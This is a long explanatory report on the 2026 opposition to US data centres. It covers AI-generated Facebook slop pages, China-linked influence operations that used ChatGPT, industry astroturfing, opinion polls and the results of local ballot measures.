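People who take part in a coordinated campaign can still sincerely hold the views they express. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a lawsuit that Alliance for a Better Utah, a small nonprofit, has filed for five residents who say that nobody consulted them properly about a huge data centre in their county. The residents' objections are their own, even though the nonprofit organised the lawsuit. Similar posts can also come from people who have never been in contact and copied a popular picture. To tell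 these cases apart, an investigator has to find out who controls and pays for the accounts, which the wording of the posts seldom reveals.

### The same farmer in every state

The Atlantic's *The Rise of Anti-AI AI Slop* reported in June 2026 that Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Michigan" and "North Carolina Life" had begun to fill with a new kind of picture that March. The most common type pairs an aerial view of farmland with a story about a proud farmer who turned down millions of dollars from a data centre developer. Another shows a message mown into a field, saying that not an inch of the land should go to a data centre.

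404 Media found hundreds of these pages, with versions of the same images for different states. The Michigan field had a lake and a water tower labeled "Michigan", and Kentucky's message mentioned bourbon and horses. One commenter observed that, according to Facebook, every farmer in every state had done this.

Nobody seems to have checked the pictures carefully. The Atlantic found a Pennsylvania landscape with a New York flag, and a protester in Texas whose sign read "PRESERVE BEFORE CLOUDS". One post still had "Here's a Michigan version in the same style" at the top.

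At least one of the stories is based on real people. Delsia Bare and her mother refused $26 million for their farmland in Kentucky. A page for fans of the Alabama Crimson Tide, a university football team, said the two women were in Alabama, gave the wrong acreage and left out their names. The caption praised "Alabama pride", and the picture seemed to copy Bare's appearance from local news coverage. Another post got the state right but replaced the family with an invented couple in denim holding two invented children.

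Pages run only for money can produce what looks like a national campaign. A page owner earns from adverts and links, so any subject that keeps people looking and commenting will do. The owner tries several subjects and finds that a threatened farm does well in Kentucky. The owner can then make the same picture for Ohio by changing one word in the prompt, and owners of other pages can copy what is popular. Facebook's recommendation system shows each version to people who are likely to react. Residents of many states see the same slogan at about the same time, although the people who posted it may have no opinion about data centres and may never have spoken to one another.

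Some of the pages probably have a common owner, since many give the same contact address. Profit is the most likely motive, but it is unproven, and 404 Media got no reply when it wrote to that address and to several pages. The pages' posts from before March could help establish the motive. An owner seeking profit would have posted whatever was popular then, and would drop data centres once people lost interest. A campaign would be more likely to stay with the subject and to ask readers to take action, such as attending a planning meeting.

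Several of the pages are run from abroad. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) identified "Indiana Life", which has 44,000 followers, and "Kansas Life" as Bangladeshi. A page owner in Bangladesh can earn more by writing about Indiana, because advertisers pay more to reach Americans. The pages' location doesn't show that any government is involved.

Michael Whitesides of Local Progress, a nonprofit that works with local elected officials, told 404 Media that the pages show how uncontroversial opposition to data centres has become. Slop makers look for subjects that will please a broad audience, and they chose this one. Whitesides is not neutral, since his organisation hears from officials who oppose data centres, but the reasoning is sound. It suggests that the pages followed public opinion more than they led it.

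Real opponents of data centres also share AI-generated pictures, so such a picture is a poor test of whether the person posting it is sincere. The Atlantic's reporter looked through dozens of local Facebook groups against data centres and found members sharing AI-generated material in almost all of them. Some commenters on the farm pictures wrote "God bless you" to the AI-generated farmers, while others were angry that a data centre had been used to make propaganda against data centres.

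### Comic strips about an electricity auction

The best-documented foreign operation on the subject was small. On 10 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), a case study dated 1 June, describes how the operators wrote prompts in Chinese to generate posts in English and Chinese, in which they posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI thinks the operators belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

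Much of their material concerned capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand is high. The people behind the material asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising prices, which households would eventually pay. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the results on X with links to genuine news stories and hashtags including #capacityauction, #datacentersuccess and #datacenters. OpenAI did not mention #AISlop, and the posts it described were about electricity bills, not the quality of AI content.

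Data centres were only one of the team's jobs. The same accounts asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write them. They also used it to polish internal reports on how to run believable Facebook characters, keep backup accounts and combine ordinary posts with paid adverts. OpenAI did not see them achieve anything as ambitious as these plans.

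OpenAI's full report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning that the posts did not spread much beyond the operation's own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such threats, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the operators had tried to interfere in it, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). It appeared to be the first time OpenAI had caught a China-linked group using its models on this subject.

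OpenAI needs data centres and is planning big ones in Ohio and Wisconsin, and its president has helped fund a political group that defends them. The company would benefit if the public saw the opposition as Chinese. Admitting that the operation failed doesn't help its case, which makes the admission more believable. Its account of who ran the operation is harder to check, because outsiders can't see the prompts or the uploaded reports.

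### Seven hundred mentions

Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) was broader and more alarming. The company, which monitors online threats for clients, examined material from January to June 2026 and described three layers of foreign activity.

The first was state media. Chinese, Russian and Iranian outlets mentioned data centres about 700 times in six months. The Russian broadcaster RT asked whether resistance was futile. A Chinese outlet published a satellite image of a data centre in Virginia with a warning about Americans' health and finances. Iranian outlets linked data centres to pollution and to Israeli companies.

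Four mentions a day across the state media of three countries is not many for one of the year's biggest business stories. Alethea did not report how many people saw them or how often American media covered the same subject. One headline, about AI sending US electricity bills "skyrocketing", could have appeared in many American newspapers. About 46 Chinese articles contrasted China's successful data centres with America's struggling ones, and Chinese-language sites repeated the theme for domestic readers.

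The second layer was covert. Storm-1516, a Russian operation, invented stories and published them on copies of well-known technology sites. One story predicted a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days. But the stories were about a data centre in Armenia, so they do little to explain why people in Ohio or Utah object to one. Alethea also listed Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel that posted about the burden on ordinary Americans. Alethea's *How State Actors and AI Slop Are Amplifying Data Center Revolt* reports that Rybar dismissed OpenAI's findings about China and called the American resistance "organic". That claim could be true even though it suited Rybar to make it.

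Alethea's third layer was AI slop, including Facebook groups run from Bangladesh under names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and TikTok accounts with AI-narrated "breaking news". These closely resemble the pages that 404 Media described as a business. Alethea said the groups and accounts were run anonymously and did not trace them to a government. Counting them as part of a foreign structure makes it look much bigger, though their owners may have no connection to Russia or China.

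Alethea says that "coordinated" reflects its own assessment of how posts were planted and amplified, but it does not publish a threshold that other researchers could apply to the same posts. It also sells the kind of monitoring that its conclusions recommend, and it advises organisations with contested building projects to assume that local discussion of them is already a target. Even so, it stated that "foreign state actors did not create this grievance", which a company selling protection from foreign interference had little commercial reason to say.

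### Looking for something bigger

Other researchers had looked for a large operation and mostly not found one. Graphika, a social media analysis company, had followed the opposition to data centres for a year on platforms including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok. In June it said it had seen no large foreign operation, with two exceptions. Science and Technology Daily's *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (2026) took its account of Graphika's work from an article in Wired. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has its own reasons for repeating the point. The article also claimed that nobody had offered any evidence of Chinese interference, although OpenAI had described the posts and how the operators made them.

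Graphika's statement is stronger evidence than the newspaper's, because a company that sells analysis of influence operations would gain attention by finding one. The statement doesn't rule out all such activity, as Graphika has also linked 119 fake accounts on ten platforms that posted about AI and data centres to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. Graphika and Alethea disagree less than it seems, because Alethea's total included openly state-owned media and Bangladeshi slop pages, neither of which is a concealed state operation.

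Darren Linvill, who helps run a Clemson University lab that tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR in June that "we haven't found much". He thinks the Chinese state cares more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of a nearby building. He could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but he saw no need for it to when so many real people were already complaining.

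The claim returned at the end of August, when X said it had found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reported that only around 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy, though its headline made the network sound like a major cause of the opposition. X did not say how many people had seen the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

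Some politicians and campaigners ignored the difference. Former congressman Chris Stewart said in Deseret News' *Chinese social media bots push anti data center talking points* (2026) that "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000". Stewart founded Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so people who want less regulation were not the only ones exaggerating.

Linvill then checked by searching his university's data from suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's own screenshots. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reported that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He thought the accounts were clearly connected to those OpenAI had described in June, and said that no real people had seen the posts.

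His search would have missed any post without that hashtag. The accounts posted two or three times each before X suspended them, so 59 accounts should have produced at least 118 posts, more than the 90 he found. But even several hundred posts would have had no effect on opinion if nobody read them. X's announcement exposing the campaign had 3.2 million views, so far more people heard about the campaign from X than from the campaign's own posts.

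X's owner, Elon Musk, also depends on data centres for his AI business. According to The Next Web, Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with an interest in building them. His description leaves out Alethea and Graphika, which sell research rather than computing, but it is a fair warning about OpenAI and X.

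### Supporters for about a dollar each

The AI industry was also spending money to influence public opinion, and the scale of its spending is easier to measure. Build American AI is a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, the political fund that QuitGPT's organisers campaign against. In early 2026 it advertised that more than 500,000 people had signed up as "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on Google and Meta adverts asking people for their contact details. That is $1.00 to $1.20 per supporter.

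These were apparently real people, though Transformer could not tell how many were committed to the group's aims. Buying adverts is a normal way to build a mailing list, but calling the result a grassroots movement without mentioning the adverts is astroturfing. Some of the adverts also made the group look like a supporter of AI regulation. One said that "Congress must act now", which someone who wants strict rules for AI could easily agree with.

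Build American AI's list can be useful even if most people on it never do anything else. Transformer compared it with Stand With Crypto, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Its long list of supporters let the industry talk about "crypto voters" instead of a few wealthy executives, and politicians who dismissed the industry risked seeming to dismiss their own constituents. Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival group Public First Action, called Build American AI's list "vaporware". Carson's group presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

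Influencers were another route. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, responded to a Wired investigation with a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). It accused Build American AI of placing undisclosed adverts with left-leaning influencers on TikTok and Instagram. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) wrote that the same investigation found a group backed by technology figures had paid for videos presenting China as a technological threat. If the influencers hid the payments, this is closer to classic astroturfing than the mailing list was, because viewers would have mistaken a paid message for the influencer's own opinion.

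On 31 August, four days after X's announcement, Build American AI started campaigning for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) listed its methods as paid adverts, research, press coverage, public education and "grassroots engagement". The group said it had $50 million, according to Moore's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026).

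The data centre companies' main trade association has also set up groups in eight states, with names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. Viewers could easily mistake them for residents' associations, just as a Facebook user might think that "Life in Texas" belongs to a Texan. Moore reported that the groups' adverts in five states had nearly 54 million views on YouTube. The groups claim, among other things, that data centres pay their own energy costs. An analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit, disputes this and points to agreements that pass the cost of transmission lines on to all customers.

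The industry has a legal right to make its case publicly, and the trade association's role is on record. Still, the known spending to defend data centres is far larger than anything researchers have documented from China against them. The Chinese contractor's budget is unpublished, but its known output on this subject was a few cartoons and comments that almost nobody saw.

### What persuasion would look like

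The number of posts measures effort rather than influence. To change a person's mind, a post has to reach them, tell them something they don't already believe, and convince them of it. Most posts from influence operations don't reach the people they are meant to persuade.

The best numbers come from six fake networks that Twitter (now X) removed before the 2022 US elections, which DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. Three had links to China and three to Iran. They produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes. DiResta, who worked on the analysis at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied such networks, concludes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

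Likes can also overstate a post's influence, because accounts in a network often like one another's posts. A post may also be popular only with people who already agree with it. Someone who writes "#Respect" under a picture of a farmer probably hasn't changed their mind because of the post. Similarly, the industry's adverts had tens of millions of views, yet opposition to data centres rose by 12 percentage points between University of Pennsylvania surveys in early 2026 and August. Opposition might have risen even more without the adverts, but view counts can't show whether it would have.

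The same surveys are evidence against a large Chinese effect. All the posts Linvill found were from January, before the first survey, so they can't easily explain a later rise.

Investigators could get better evidence by tracing one distinctive claim from a fake account to real people. They could check whether a genuine account with a large following repeated it, whether a local newspaper printed it and whether anyone raised it at a council meeting. An invented detail is especially useful because people could not have picked it up from ordinary news. The Chinese operation mostly linked to true stories about electricity prices, so a resident who complains about those prices may have read about them in a newspaper rather than in the operation's posts.

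Researchers could also show the posts to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves' opinions a few weeks later. That would test whether the posts can persuade anyone, but not whether enough people saw them to matter. To test that, they would need to compare similar towns with different levels of exposure, before and after the posts appeared, or find out what changed when a platform removed the accounts. None of the companies has published either kind of study for data centres.

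The Atlantic describes one case in which a false claim clearly led people to act. On Long Island, an AI-generated search summary contained an error about a planned data centre, and so many people read it that residents planned a protest. A town official had to correct the rumour. The error came from the search engine's AI, and no foreign operator was involved.

Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, who halted data centre construction there in August, said China was trying to influence the debate but that his own decision came from listening to constituents. His denial is weak evidence by itself, because a politician is unlikely to admit to having been fooled by foreign propaganda, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

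### Accusing real opponents

Andy Lee Roth, of the media watchdog Project Censored, argues that officials and companies could stretch Alethea's distinction between "organic" and "coordinated" opposition to discredit anyone who criticises AI. Critics might keep quiet for fear of being called foreign agents. He also points out that Alethea studied data centres and offered no evidence that foreign states had planted or amplified complaints about other issues, such as AI's effects on inequality.

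This began before Alethea published anything. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor, was promoting Stratos, a Utah data centre project planned to cover about twice the area of Manhattan. In May he claimed his team had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government, and he named current and former employees of Alliance for a Better Utah and of Elevate Strategies, a firm that advises Democratic candidates.

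Both organisations denied the accusation. According to the nonprofit's communications director, O'Leary said he had evidence of millions of dollars coming from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax filings and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in each year of the past decade. The nonprofit's staff made a fundraising video mocking the accusation. O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions about the claim. He later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size.

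Industry groups made a more cautious version of the claim to Axios in June. They had collected posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, but admitted they could not say how many such posts came from China or its proxies. Several of their examples repeated real news. One account based in Africa complained about failing water pressure near a Meta data centre in Georgia, drawing on reporting by The New York Times. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA compared the accusation to the old habit of blaming "outside agitators".

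The attempts at foreign interference that outsiders have been able to examine were feeble. *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have aggressively amplified American opposition while Beijing subsidises its own data centres, and it supports the inquiries that House Republicans have opened. China does have a motive, since slower construction in the US would help its own AI companies, but a motive and an attempt don't show that the interference had an effect.

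DiResta defends the work more persuasively, arguing that platforms should remove fake networks even when they fail, because an account that nobody follows today can build credibility and become useful later. Both OpenAI and Alethea said clearly that the opposition was genuine, so people who cite them to prove the opposite are misusing them. DiResta thinks some on the left made the same mistake after 2016, when they blamed too much on "Russian bots".

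DiResta favours the remedy Twitter used in 2022, when it gave outside researchers the removed posts so they could check who was behind them and whether anybody had paid attention. X instead published a few screenshots and a large number. Linvill could test X's claim only because one screenshot showed an obscure hashtag and his university had kept a copy of the deleted posts.

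## Data centres, polls and votes

Campaigns against the data centres that companies are building to train and run AI systems have won more public votes than any other part of the opposition to AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in 40 of 41 local contests in the US chose the side that wanted to limit data centres. If anger about AI slop helped produce those results, it has had a large political effect, even though few people used the #AISlop hashtag.

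### What residents object to

In March 2026 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 71% were opposed, including 48% strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant near their homes. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of four percentage points (Gallup, 2026).

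A month later Gallup asked members of its online panel to explain their position in their own words. Open-ended answers are more useful than a fixed list for judging the role of slop, because anyone angry about AI videos could say so.

| Reason opponents gave | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Excessive use of resources | About 50%, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy |
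| Harm to local life, such as traffic or loss of land | About 20% |
| Costs, such as higher utility bills or public spending | About 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| Worries about AI itself | Most of the remaining answers; no figure given |

Mentions of slop could only appear in the last row. Gallup did not break that row down, and its size can't be found by subtraction because the other four add up to more than 100%. Some opponents may have mentioned low-quality content, but far more mentioned water, power and their neighbourhood.

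These complaints follow from how a data centre works. The computers need electricity day and night, and the grid may need new lines and power stations whose cost other customers share. Many sites use water for cooling, and the cooling equipment and backup generators make noise. Supporters point to jobs, investment and property taxes (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But a finished data centre employs few people for its size, and a town that offers a tax break to attract one gives up some of that tax revenue.

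### How a town finds out

A local fight often begins after developers and officials have been talking for months. The developer looks for land near a strong power connection and may ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements. If the land is zoned for farming or housing, the council has to rezone it, so it publishes a notice and takes comments before voting. Residents may have only a few weeks to read technical documents, find one another and persuade a majority of the council. If they lose, they can sue or, in some places, collect signatures to put a question on the ballot.

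Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people, went through nearly all of this. In July 2025 its mayor, Blake Hankey, and the mayor of nearby Fargo signed confidentiality agreements with the developer Applied Digital. Residents learned of the project in August, about three weeks before construction began, according to *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer* (Rogelberg, 2026). In September the council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry.

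Michael Swartz, a software developer who had lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, was worried about noise because an elementary school stood within about a mile of the site. He says the council did not let him speak at a meeting. He and other residents then formed a group called Voices of Harwood. Greenwood (2026) reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that residents also raised concerns about water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and Harwood's small-town character. Applied Digital told Rogelberg that it holds far more public meetings than the law requires.

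By January 2026 the group had drafted a town charter amendment, which it considered stronger than an ordinary local law. The amendment would have required an independent review of the technical information, at least one public hearing, and written reasons backed by "substantial" evidence before the council could approve a large industrial project. It would not have stopped the data centre already under construction.

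The mayor opposed the amendment. The regional chamber of commerce and a coalition of residents paid for leaflets against it. Swartz also blamed a rewritten summary on the ballot, which he said made the proposal sound burdensome. He told the Minot Daily News (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026) that a voter who had seen only the summary might well have rejected the amendment, and that he probably would have too. The amendment lost 325 to 105.

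Voters were deciding whether to add a review process for future industrial projects, though newspapers described this as the one town that voted for data centres. Their votes did not necessarily reflect their views on the existing data centre, since opponents could find the process too cumbersome and supporters could want more hearings next time. Hankey also objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centres. The director of the state's League of Cities saw the vote as local democracy working properly, though residents who had only a few weeks' notice of the original project may disagree.

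### Forty-one contests in ten states

Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks US elections, counted 41 local measures on data centres. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) reports that 13 of them would have helped data centres or expressed support for them, and voters rejected all 13. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quoted the same total from the broadcaster CNBC, which put the measures in 10 states but was slightly wrong to describe them all as restricting data centre construction.

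| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a complete ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, for instance on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month halt | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules that limit where data centres can go | 2 |
| Approved a rule that voters must agree to certain large developments | 2 |
| Approved financial guarantees from developers who want tax incentives | 1 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
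| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps that would have helped particular projects | 6 |
| Rejected extra review of large developments (Harwood) | 1 |

Nine of the 41 had no legal force. The other 32 could change what a developer may build, and 17 of those were full or partial bans. Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell. The Harwood project, at 280 megawatts, would have been about 11 times that limit.

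Another tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), counted 45 measures. It included questions specifically about data centres, among them agreements with developers and approval rules written to stop a particular site. The difference may come from Maine, where the state does not publish results for local questions. Ballotpedia listed four measures there, while The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* reported eight towns. In both trackers, Harwood was the only exception.

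Voters had also favoured limits in all six local contests earlier in 2026. *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026) reports that voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, responded to unwanted construction by giving themselves a veto over some tax incentives. In June, early results in Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000, pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban on data centres, according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026).

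These contests are not a random sample of American towns. Ohio supplied 21 of the 41, and a question usually reaches the ballot because a project has already caused a dispute. Local restrictions also depend on the law as well as public opinion. MultiState, a company that monitors state and local policy, linked the spread of local measures to the Maine governor's veto of a statewide halt, and noted that only 23 states let citizens put measures on the ballot. Caltech researchers found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 Michigan counties had a ban and only one Texas county did.

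The wording of the measures also suggests that AI slop was not the campaigners' main concern. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, needs 20 megawatts of electricity or uses 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, set a threshold of $450 million for one site. These rules depend on a project's size, cost and use of resources, so they would apply equally to a data centre that generated videos and one that stored hospital records.

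### Where low-quality content ranks

Some surveys can't show whether slop matters to people because they don't offer it as an answer. In one such survey, in January 2026, Pew Research Center asked 8,512 US adults whether data centres were "mostly good or bad" for five things. *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 39% thought them mostly bad for the environment, 38% for home energy costs and 30% for the quality of life nearby. On local jobs, more people thought them good (25%) than bad (15%).

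Surveys about AI in general come closer. King's College London and the research programme Responsible AI UK commissioned a survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) reported that 42% deliberately limited their use of AI. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance, chosen by 29%, followed by a preference for their existing way of working, at 22%. If poor-quality output was an option, at most 22% chose it.

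That question was about using AI, though, and most people encounter slop that somebody else made with it. A person can ask a chatbot for recipes every day and still be sick of AI pictures on Facebook. Another result is closer to the complaints about feeds, with 70% saying it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. It doesn't show what kind of exposure bothered them, but it resembles the frustration of the Reddit users whose "not interested" buttons had no effect.

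Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer, which had seen the research in early 2026. Few people would call a badly drawn picture a threat, so slop would probably rank low on such a question even if it annoyed more people than anything else. The finding is therefore better evidence of what could enlarge the movement than of what people dislike most.

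### The building or the industry?

The evidence so far suggests that people oppose data centres for ordinary local reasons, but researchers at the University of Virginia concluded that people treat a data centre as a chance to judge the whole AI industry. Since June 2026 they have collected more than 7,300 responses for the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). In one experiment they compared reactions to a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant and a landfill. They concluded that people judged the other three facilities by their own advantages and drawbacks.

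*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) attributes the opposition to anxiety about AI and to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government. People also expected a data centre to bring fewer local jobs and benefits than a warehouse. The institute isn't neutral, since it believes that US national security depends on data centres. But its explanation is unfavourable to the industry, because a company can promise quieter fans much more easily than it can gain people's trust.

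A Harvard survey, however, found that expected effects on local quality of life mattered more than electricity prices in how Americans judged data centres. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes the survey, which YouGov conducted in November 2025. It asked 1,000 Americans about a data centre, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a large warehouse. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed it, concluded that Americans judge data centres "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby", by weighing benefits against burdens.

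Both may have been right when they asked, because opinion moved quickly in the more than six months between the Harvard survey and the first of the Virginia studies. Axios reported that opposition to new local data centres in University of Pennsylvania surveys was 61% in early August 2026, up 12 percentage points from February and March. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, found a similar trend in Pew's surveys between January and September, although many people were still unsure.

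The levels in these polls are less reliable than the trends. The Pennsylvania figures imply that 49% were opposed in late winter, when Gallup found 71%. Gallup offered no middle option between favouring and opposing, which probably pushed some undecided people into opposition. *Data centers are Americans’ least favored form of development* reports a poll on ten kinds of local building, conducted for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. In that poll, 46% opposed a data centre and 26% supported one, so more than a quarter took neither side. The data centre still came last, well behind a power plant.

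If the Virginia researchers are right, slop could influence votes on data centres. People's views of the AI industry may depend partly on the AI content they see, and a data centre gives them something nearby to vote against. But distrust of the industry could just as easily come from layoffs, chatbots that harm teenagers, or executives' warnings about extinction. The experiment compared data centres with landfills, and did not separate the effect of slop from the effects of these other concerns.

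### Testing the link in both directions

Someone who hates slop and votes against a data centre may have disliked the slop first, then turned against data centres after wondering what was producing it. Or they may have had separate complaints about their feed and their electricity bill, and "anti-AI" later became a convenient name for both.

The argument that slop came first rests mainly on waste. The less people value what AI produces, the less noise or expense they will put up with for it. *The Fight Over Data Centers*, published by the Sierra Club, a US environmental organisation, quotes a Virginia campaigner named Schlossberg making this kind of argument. She wanted people to consider whether asking ChatGPT which Netflix series to watch was worth the damage she expected from new data centres. Some of the London marchers who complained about water also thought AI was mostly good for making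 memes, and a few Reddit users had objected to slop on environmental grounds. But Schlossberg's example is a trivial question to a chatbot, which need not involve slop.

More of the evidence favours separate grievances. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres for years before the November votes. Transformer reported that the environmental group Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations against data centres elsewhere in the UK on the weekend of the first March Against the Machines. The group also supported the London march, so an existing environmental campaign was backing an AI protest. Harwood's campaigners started with a building site near a school.

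The Spokesman-Review reported that 69% of Virginia voters said in 2023 that they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community, and that far fewer said so when pollsters repeated the question. Complaints about slop increased over roughly the same period, but so did the number and size of proposed data centres and the amount of news about them. The timing therefore can't show whether slop contributed to the decline.

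A survey on both subjects would probably find that people who dislike slop are also more likely to oppose data centres. This wouldn't show that slop turns people against data centres. Distrust of technology companies could produce the same result by making people more likely to dislike slop and to oppose data centres, even if slop itself had no effect on what anyone thinks of a data centre.

| | Dislike slop | Of these, oppose data centres | Don't mind slop | Of these, oppose data centres |
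|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who distrust the companies | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| 500 who trust them | 200 | 80 (40%) | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Everyone | 600 | 400 (67%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |

In the bottom row, people who dislike slop are 17 percentage points more likely to oppose data centres. In each of the two groups above it, the difference is zero. A pollster who did not ask about trust would see only the bottom row and might conclude that slop was turning people against data centres.

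The influence could also run the other way. Someone who joins a Facebook group to fight a data centre may start to notice the AI pictures common in those groups, and dislike them because of the fight. The direction of influence is also unclear in Pew Research Center's *Americans who have heard more about data centers are more negative*, which reports that 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Learning about data centres may have made people more critical, but people who were already worried may have read more about them, and a proposal for one nearby could cause both.

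A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, would do better. Researchers could take people who had no objection to data centres in the spring and see whether those who disliked slop were more likely to oppose data centres by the autumn. They could also test the reverse, whether opponents of data centres were more likely to turn against slop later. Pew already surveys a standing panel of Americans, so the main addition would be a question about slop. Even then, something else could happen between the two rounds and affect the groups differently.

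Researchers could also ask campaigners what made them join, letting them answer in their own words before showing them a list of suggested reasons. The survey would have to include people who joined and later drifted away. It would work best soon after people joined, because after a year of meetings about AI, an activist may wrongly remember having been angry about all of it from the start. An experiment could avoid relying on memory by showing slop to a random half of the participants before asking everyone about a data centre, though a few minutes of slop may not have the same effect as a year of it.

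### A loud minority?

Some people doubt that the anger means much. They see the critics as a small group who post a lot while everyone else quietly uses AI more and more. There is evidence for parts of this view, since very few people use the hashtag and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users during the QuitGPT boycott. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* argues that hostility to data centres rests mostly on "misinformation and social panic". Its example is Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the wealthiest US counties, which had the country's largest cluster of data centres before the AI boom.

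Loudoun's experience is fair evidence that a data centre doesn't have to ruin the place around it. It is less useful for predicting the effects of new sites that are much larger or in towns that aren't rich. Virginians, who have lived with data centres longer than almost anyone, have become far less comfortable with them. Opinion has also shifted in regions far from the main cluster, which suggests that some people are reacting more to news reports than to noise, though those reports may still be accurate.

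E&E News' *The tech industry’s political maze on AI data centers* reported a POLITICO poll suggesting that national opinion was "still up for grabs" despite fierce local disputes. Surveys from later in 2026 give less support to that view. In the YouGov poll that Axios cited in August, 47% of Americans thought new data centres were bad for the country and 24% thought they were good. The question did not mention respondents' own neighbourhoods.

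The votes are harder to dismiss than polls, because people had to turn out and the results had consequences. Opposition also crosses party lines. Gallup found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed local data centres, with no meaningful difference by age, education or income. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, who told The New York Times that the opposition was a "bottom up, organic movement". Alexander's own state representative had learned from residents how angry people were.

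Contests between candidates are harder to interpret, because voters are also choosing a party and a person. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. Husted had supported tax breaks for data centres, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). No one can say how many votes he lost as a result. In Wyoming's Republican primaries in August, two candidates for governor who promised to halt data centre construction lost, while Chuck Gray, who had attacked AI and data centres, won the nomination for the state's only seat in the US House, according to News From The States (2026).

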